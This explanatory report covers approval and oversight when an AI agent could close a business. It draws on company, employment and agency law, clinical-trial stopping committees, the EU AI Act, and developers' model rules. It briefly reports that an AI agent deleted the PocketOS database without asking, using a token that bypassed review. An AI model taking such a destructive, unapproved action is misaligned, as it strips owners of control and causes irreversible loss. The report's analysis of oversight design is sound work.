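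Sign-off also has to be enforced where the action takes place. The PocketOS agent used a token that allowed it to delete the volume directly, so even a careful reviewer would never have seen a request. A shop's bank, web host and landlord should each know which instructions need the owner's confirmation. A delay before deletion, like Railway's, gives some protection even if a reviewer approves it by mistake.

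An owner can also measure how well a reviewer pays attention. As in Anthropic's experiment, the owner could occasionally send the reviewer a proposal to close something clearly healthy, using a system where approval has no effect. After a few dozen of these, the owner would have a rough catch rate for that reviewer to use in the sign-off test. The planted proposals should be rare, since each one gives the reviewer another request to read.

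## Which terminations already need approval: laws and developers' rules

An owner can decide how much authority to give an agent, but some closures need other people's agreement whatever the owner prefers. Company law determines who may end a company, and employment law gives workers time to prepare. AI developers have also written rules about when their models should stop and ask.

### Ending a company

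In Delaware, the US state where many large American companies are registered, a company's board and its shareholders normally both have to agree to dissolve it. Under the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, a majority of the whole board must first pass a resolution to dissolve. Holders of a majority of all the voting shares must then approve it, not just a majority of the votes cast. In a company with 1,000 voting shares, 400 votes in favour and 200 against would not be enough. Shareholders can also dissolve the company without the board, but only if every voting shareholder consents in writing.

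Ordinary decisions need much less support than a dissolution. The Delaware Code lets a company set the minimum attendance at a board meeting as low as a third of the directors, and a majority of those present can then act. On a board of nine, two directors at a meeting of three could approve a new supplier, but a dissolution would need five. Every director must be a natural person, so an AI agent can draft the resolution but cannot vote on it.

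A sale of all or nearly all of a company's assets also needs a majority of the voting shares, at a meeting with at least 20 days' notice. An agent therefore can't avoid the shareholders' vote by selling everything and leaving an empty company. The main exception is property that secures a debt, which a lender can take without a vote.

In Great Britain, shareholders can end a company by special resolution, which needs at least 75% of the votes. *Part IV Winding Up of Companies Registered under the Companies Acts* requires the company to first give written notice to certain lenders with a floating charge, which is security over changing assets such as stock. Shareholders must then wait five business days before passing the resolution, unless those lenders agree in writing to it sooner. A liquidator then takes over from the directors. Only a licensed individual can be a liquidator, so an AI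 agent cannot formally carry out this kind of wind-down.

The cheaper strike-off procedure, which would suit the small online shop, requires a majority of the directors to apply. They must send copies of the application to shareholders, employees and creditors within seven days.

#### What protects creditors

Delaware protects creditors mainly after the vote. The company continues to exist for three years to settle its affairs, but it may not carry on its old business. It can invite claims by publishing a notice and mailing it to known creditors, who have at least 60 days to reply. A creditor who got the notice and missed the deadline loses the claim. If the company rejects any claims, it cannot pay shareholders until 150 days after the last rejection notice. A company that skips this procedure must instead provide for claims likely to emerge within ten years.

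Either way, creditors come before shareholders, and creditors of equal rank share any shortfall in proportion to what the company owes them. Creditors may be able to recover money already paid to a shareholder. If a shareholder with 10% of the shares received $5,000 and a creditor is still owed $20,000, the shareholder may have to pay the creditor 10% of the claim or the amount received, whichever is less, which here is $2,000. An agent that handles the payments should therefore send nothing to the owner until it has dealt with the creditors.

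British directors who want the shareholders to control a liquidation must declare that the company can pay its debts in full within 12 months. Otherwise the creditors can choose the liquidator. The declaration can be wrong. In a case before the English judge Purle, a company began a solvent liquidation in December 2014 but failed to notify HSBC, which held a floating charge. The tax authority then increased its claim by many millions of pounds, and the following August the company switched to the procedure for insolvent companies. An agent that sees only a shop's accounts could miss a disputed tax bill in the same way.

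#### Reversing the decision

A Delaware company can revoke its dissolution within three years, or longer if a court has extended the wind-down. The Delaware Code's *Renewal, Revival, Extension and Restoration of Certificate of Incorporation or Charter* requires another board resolution and another majority of the voting shares. The company must also pay the state taxes it would have owed in the meantime, and choose a new name if another company has taken the old one. The Code of the District of Columbia's *Revocation of dissolution* allows only 120 days.

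British shareholders cannot cancel a liquidation by voting again, but a court can halt it or restore the company after dissolution. In both countries, these procedures bring back the legal entity but not the stock, the lease or the staff.

### Notice to workers

The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988 generally applies to employers with at least 100 full-time workers. If such an employer closes a site and 50 or more workers lose their jobs, it must give 60 days' written notice to the workers or their union, the state and the local government. An employer that fails to give notice can owe each worker up to 60 days of pay and benefits. The small shop has one employee, far below the 100-worker threshold.

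The Act requires employers to tell workers and officials about a closure in advance, but it doesn't let anyone forbid it. An agent that recommends closing a factory in March therefore needs to count wages up to May as part of the cost of closing, even if the factory has no work for its staff. Much of that cost benefits the workers, who have time to look for other jobs while they are still paid.

Announcing a possible closure can also cause it, because lenders and customers may leave when they hear. The Act makes an exception for a company that is trying to raise money to stay open, if it reasonably believes that giving notice would prevent it from getting the money. The Labor Department's rules also let an employer give conditional notice, such as that a plant will close if a customer does not renew a major contract. An owner could use such a notice for a stopping rule that depends on one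 definite event, but a rule based on a running total of sales would probably be too vague.

### What "run the shop" allows

Suppose an owner tells an agent to run the shop and never mentions closing it. If the agent were a person, agency law would determine what that instruction authorizes. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law by the American Law Institute, gives agents authority to do what they reasonably believe the owner wants, based on what the owner has said and done. They may also do whatever is necessary or incidental to the owner's aims.

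Under an earlier edition, the *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958), the authority to manage a business normally includes making the usual contracts, buying supplies, hiring and dismissing staff, and selling goods in the ordinary way. These powers are all for keeping a business running, so an instruction to "run the shop" almost certainly does not include permission to close it.

A manager could take several steps of a wind-down under ordinary authority. Dismissing one employee, holding a clearance sale and cancelling a supplier's order are all normal in a healthy shop, but together they can close it. Under the Uniform Partnership Act of 1914, a model law that most US states adopted, a partner needed the consent of all the others to do anything that would make it impossible to carry on the ordinary business. An owner could put the same test into an agent's instructions, so that the agent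 must ask before any step that would leave the shop unable to trade.

The 1958 edition makes an exception for unforeseen emergencies. An agent who cannot reach the owner may then do what seems necessary to prevent a substantial loss. A manager whose freezers fail overnight can sell the food cheaply, but the failure would rarely justify ending the lease.

A manager without authority to close a business still has a duty to report on it. The 2006 edition requires agents to make reasonable efforts to tell the owner facts the owner would want to know. A manager who expects the shop to run out of money by June must therefore try to tell the owner, even though the manager can't decide whether to close it.

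#### Mistakes that bind the owner

An owner may also have to honour an act that they never authorised. Under the rule of apparent authority, the owner is bound if their own words or conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent could act for them. If the owner has told the landlord to settle everything with the agent, the landlord may be able to rely on the agent's notice to end the lease. The owner can reduce this risk by telling the landlord beforehand that only a signed letter from the owner can end the lease.

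None of these rules treats software as an agent. The 2006 edition classes computer programs as tools of the people who use them, and treats a malfunction like that of any other tool. A court might therefore treat an AI agent's notice as the owner's own, making it harder for the owner to argue that the agent exceeded its authority. Courts have decided few cases about software that acts this independently, so the owner should not rely on the law to undo the agent's mistakes.

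### Stopping a clinical trial

Medical researchers have long separated the people who run a project from those who judge whether to end it. In many large trials, an independent data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians reviews the results several times before the planned end. It can recommend stopping if the treatment clearly works, does harm, or is unlikely to prove useful.

The researchers fix the boundaries for stopping in advance because repeated checks produce false alarms. If a treatment has no effect and the committee checks five times at the usual 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of finding an apparent effect at least once. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a common solution in 1979, which demands much stronger evidence early on. With five equally spaced checks and a 5% overall risk of error, the boundary at check $k$ is

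$$z_k=2.04\sqrt{\frac{5}{k}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the difference between the two groups of patients, measured in standard errors. The boundary falls from 4.56 at the first check to 2.04 at the last. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the first boundary about five times in a million. The last boundary is close to 1.96, the value for a trial with only one check. Like the sequential tests for noisy sales, this method controls the risk of error over the whole period. An agent that ran an ordinary 5% test on the shop's accounts every month would eventually conclude that almost any shop that breaks even should close.

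The committee considers the boundaries but does not have to follow them. For example, a new drug's results might cross the boundary for benefit while the committee is still worried about a side effect that takes longer to appear.

#### Why the committee only recommends

The committee sees the results for each treatment group, while the sponsor (usually a drug company or a research institute) generally does not. If the sponsor or the doctors knew which treatment was ahead, they might recruit different patients or care for them differently. The sponsor also has a financial interest in the result, so it should not interpret the early results. But the sponsor is legally responsible for the trial, and may know about other studies or a regulator's requirements. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2006 guidance therefore treats the committee as an adviser and normally leaves the final decision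 to the sponsor.

When a committee recommends continuing the trial, it usually reports only that recommendation, to limit what the sponsor learns. A shop's owner has no such reason to stay uninformed and should see the figures.

#### Early stops exaggerate

*Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler et al., 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that had not. A trial's relative risk is the risk of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the risk without it, so a lower figure means a larger benefit. On average, the relative risk in the trials that stopped early was 0.71 times that in the others. If the other trials found a relative risk of 0.80, a 20% reduction in risk, the trials that stopped early would find about 0.57, a 43% reduction. This exaggeration of the benefit was largest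 in trials with fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or heart attacks.

This happens because a trial is most likely to cross the boundary when chance has made the treatment look better than it is. The comparison probably overstates the problem somewhat, because the trials that did not stop early include more in which chance made the treatment look worse than it is.

For closures the effect should work in reverse, much like the hot stove effect. An agent that closes shops when sales fall to a threshold will tend to close them after unlucky months, so their records will look worse than their true prospects. The agent should therefore base its starting belief about a shop on all similar shops, including those that recovered.

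#### Where the comparison fails

The owner of a single shop has no equivalent of a trial's control group, which lets the committee see how similar patients do without the treatment. A shop can also change its products while it is running, whereas a trial has a planned end and a fixed question.

A trial that ends early may still have answered its question, and patients can often go on to the better treatment, but a closed shop loses its customers and much of the value of its stock. The committee also does not run the trial, whereas a shop's agent would be judging the results of its own work from records it keeps itself. An owner who wants the equivalent of a committee therefore needs a separate reviewer with direct access to the accounts.

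### The EU's rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it safely with a stop button or similar means. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too readily.

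High-risk systems include those for certain listed uses, such as credit scoring and the control of critical infrastructure. The list doesn't include closing a business, but it does include decisions to end someone's employment. If an agent winds down a French shop, the rule could cover dismissing its staff but not ending the lease, selling the stock or dissolving the company. Luna recommended dismissing a shop worker in San Francisco, where the Act would not normally have applied.

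Article 14 generally requires that people be able to intervene, not that they approve each decision. But when a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other bodily features, at least two competent people must normally confirm the identification before anyone acts on it.

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a European employee who loses a job through a fully automated decision has to rely on other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, which restrict such decisions.

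### What developers tell their models

Anthropic uses a written constitution to train its general-access Claude models, and published a new version in January 2026. The constitution asks Claude to take special care with potentially destructive actions, because the moment before such an action is when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. It also says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, so Claude should look for ways to save time, such as sending a question while it continues with other work, or making choices that someone can reverse later.

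The constitution also covers work that has gone on too long. If Claude notices that nobody knows a process is still running, or that activity continues around a settled question, it may bring the work to an orderly close or at least seek a person's attention. This allows Claude to end its own pointless activity, such as a weekly report that nobody reads, but it would be a stretch to read it as permission to end an owner's lease.

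OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it revised the document in October 2026 because models that take more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. One of the Model Spec's five values is to minimise harm, which includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

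According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new edition of the spec asks OpenAI's GPT models to support people who try to oversee, correct or shut them down. The models should not get around a prohibition by delegating, so an agent that may not close a shop may not have another agent close it. They should also check with a user who might regret a request on reflection. But a model may not treat its prediction of what the user will decide as the user's decision, so an agent that is confident the owner would agree to a closure still has to ask.

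Owners now have more freedom because the rule that models should limit side effects has moved from the "root" level, which no user or developer can override, to the "user" level, where an explicit instruction can set it aside. An owner could, for example, tell an agent to end, without asking, any contract it considers unnecessary. Mowshowitz regrets the change but reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference. A related rule, still at the root level, requires models to treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a test. Without it, an agent that suspected it was in a simulation might delete a real shop's data.

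An earlier edition, OpenAI (2025), has more practical detail. It required the user and the model to agree on which goals the model may pursue, what it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. Each agreement needed a time limit, after which the model would stop acting until somebody confirmed a new one. Before an irreversible step, the model was supposed to reduce the risks, for instance by making a backup or doing a trial run. In one example, a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, and it offers to archive them instead. The edition also warned against asking for too many trivial confirmations.

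The same edition banned models from pursuing their own survival as a goal. This matters if closing a shop would also end the agent's work there, because the agent may not count its own continued operation as a reason to keep the shop open. It may still tell the owner that the shop has good prospects.

These documents describe intended behaviour, and actual behaviour can differ. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Three months after Anthropic published its constitution, a Claude model deleted the PocketOS database without asking.

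### How the rules compare

| What ends | Who recommends | Who decides | Notice | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware company | A majority of the whole board | Holders of a majority of all voting shares | 10 to 60 days before the shareholders' meeting | Yes, usually within three years, by the same two votes |
| British company in voluntary liquidation | Usually the directors | Shareholders with 75% of the votes | Five business days for certain lenders | Only by a court |
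| Large US workplace | Usually managers | The employer | 60 days for workers and officials | It can reopen, but workers may have left |
| Clinical trial | The monitoring committee | The sponsor | No standard period | Rarely, once patients change treatment |
| A job, through a high-risk AI system in the EU | The AI system | The employer, whose overseer can override the system | None in Article 14 | The overseer must be able to reverse the system's output |
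| Something an AI agent would destroy | The agent | The user, if the agent asks | None | Often not |

In most of these cases, the person closest to the work cannot end it alone. Company law gives the decision to shareholders, who would lose their investment, and gives creditors and workers notice or a claim on the company's money instead of a vote. Approval is also required for actions that have the same result under another name, which is why Delaware requires a shareholder vote to sell nearly all of a company's assets.

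The developers' rules are much less exact. They do not specify who must approve a closure when a shop has several owners, and they set no notice period for employees or landlords. An owner therefore has to add these details to the agent's instructions, for example that both owners must approve a closure and that the employee must get a month's notice before the last day of trading.

### When approval keeps a failing business open

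One objection to requiring approval is that it makes closing harder but not continuing. Shareholders don't have to vote each year to keep a company alive. If only closing needs approval, failing projects will last longer, especially when the founders must give the approval.

Suppose three founders each own a third of a company, and two of them want to close it. Their 67% of the votes would be enough in Delaware but not in Great Britain, where the third founder can block the resolution. If closing now would leave £60,000 and the company loses £5,000 a month, a year of disagreement would use up the £60,000.

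British company law lets founders write into the articles, a company's basic rules, that the company will close on a certain date or after a certain event. An ordinary resolution, which needs a simple majority, is then enough to close it, according to the Insolvency Service's *Matters applicable to all voluntary liquidations* (2014). For example, if the articles name a fall in cash below £80,000 as the event, the two founders can vote to close the company once that happens. This stopping rule has legal force, but somebody still has to call the vote.

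Delaware lets a company set an expiry date for itself. The company ends on that date even if nobody files the paperwork, so its owners have to act if they want it to continue. Delaware law also provides that if the two equal shareholders of a joint venture cannot agree whether to end it, either can take the matter to court, and the court may dissolve the company.

As the Insolvency Service's *Voluntary Liquidation* notes, a court can also order a British company into liquidation, and an unpaid creditor can apply for such an order. British directors have a personal reason not to wait for one. If they carry on trading after they should have realised that the company could not avoid insolvent liquidation, a court can make them contribute to its debts, unless they then did everything they should have to limit creditors' losses. An agent's forecasts could become evidence in such a case, because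 a director who had received a report showing no way to avoid insolvency would find it hard to argue later that nobody could have known.

An owner can apply the same idea to an agent by requiring approval to continue as well as approval to close. The agent might have to submit its latest accounts every six months and ask for permission to keep trading. The instructions must also cover what happens if the owner doesn't answer. Closing the shop by default would be dangerous, because the owner may just be ill or on holiday. It is safer for the agent to finish its existing orders and contact a second person the owner named in advance.
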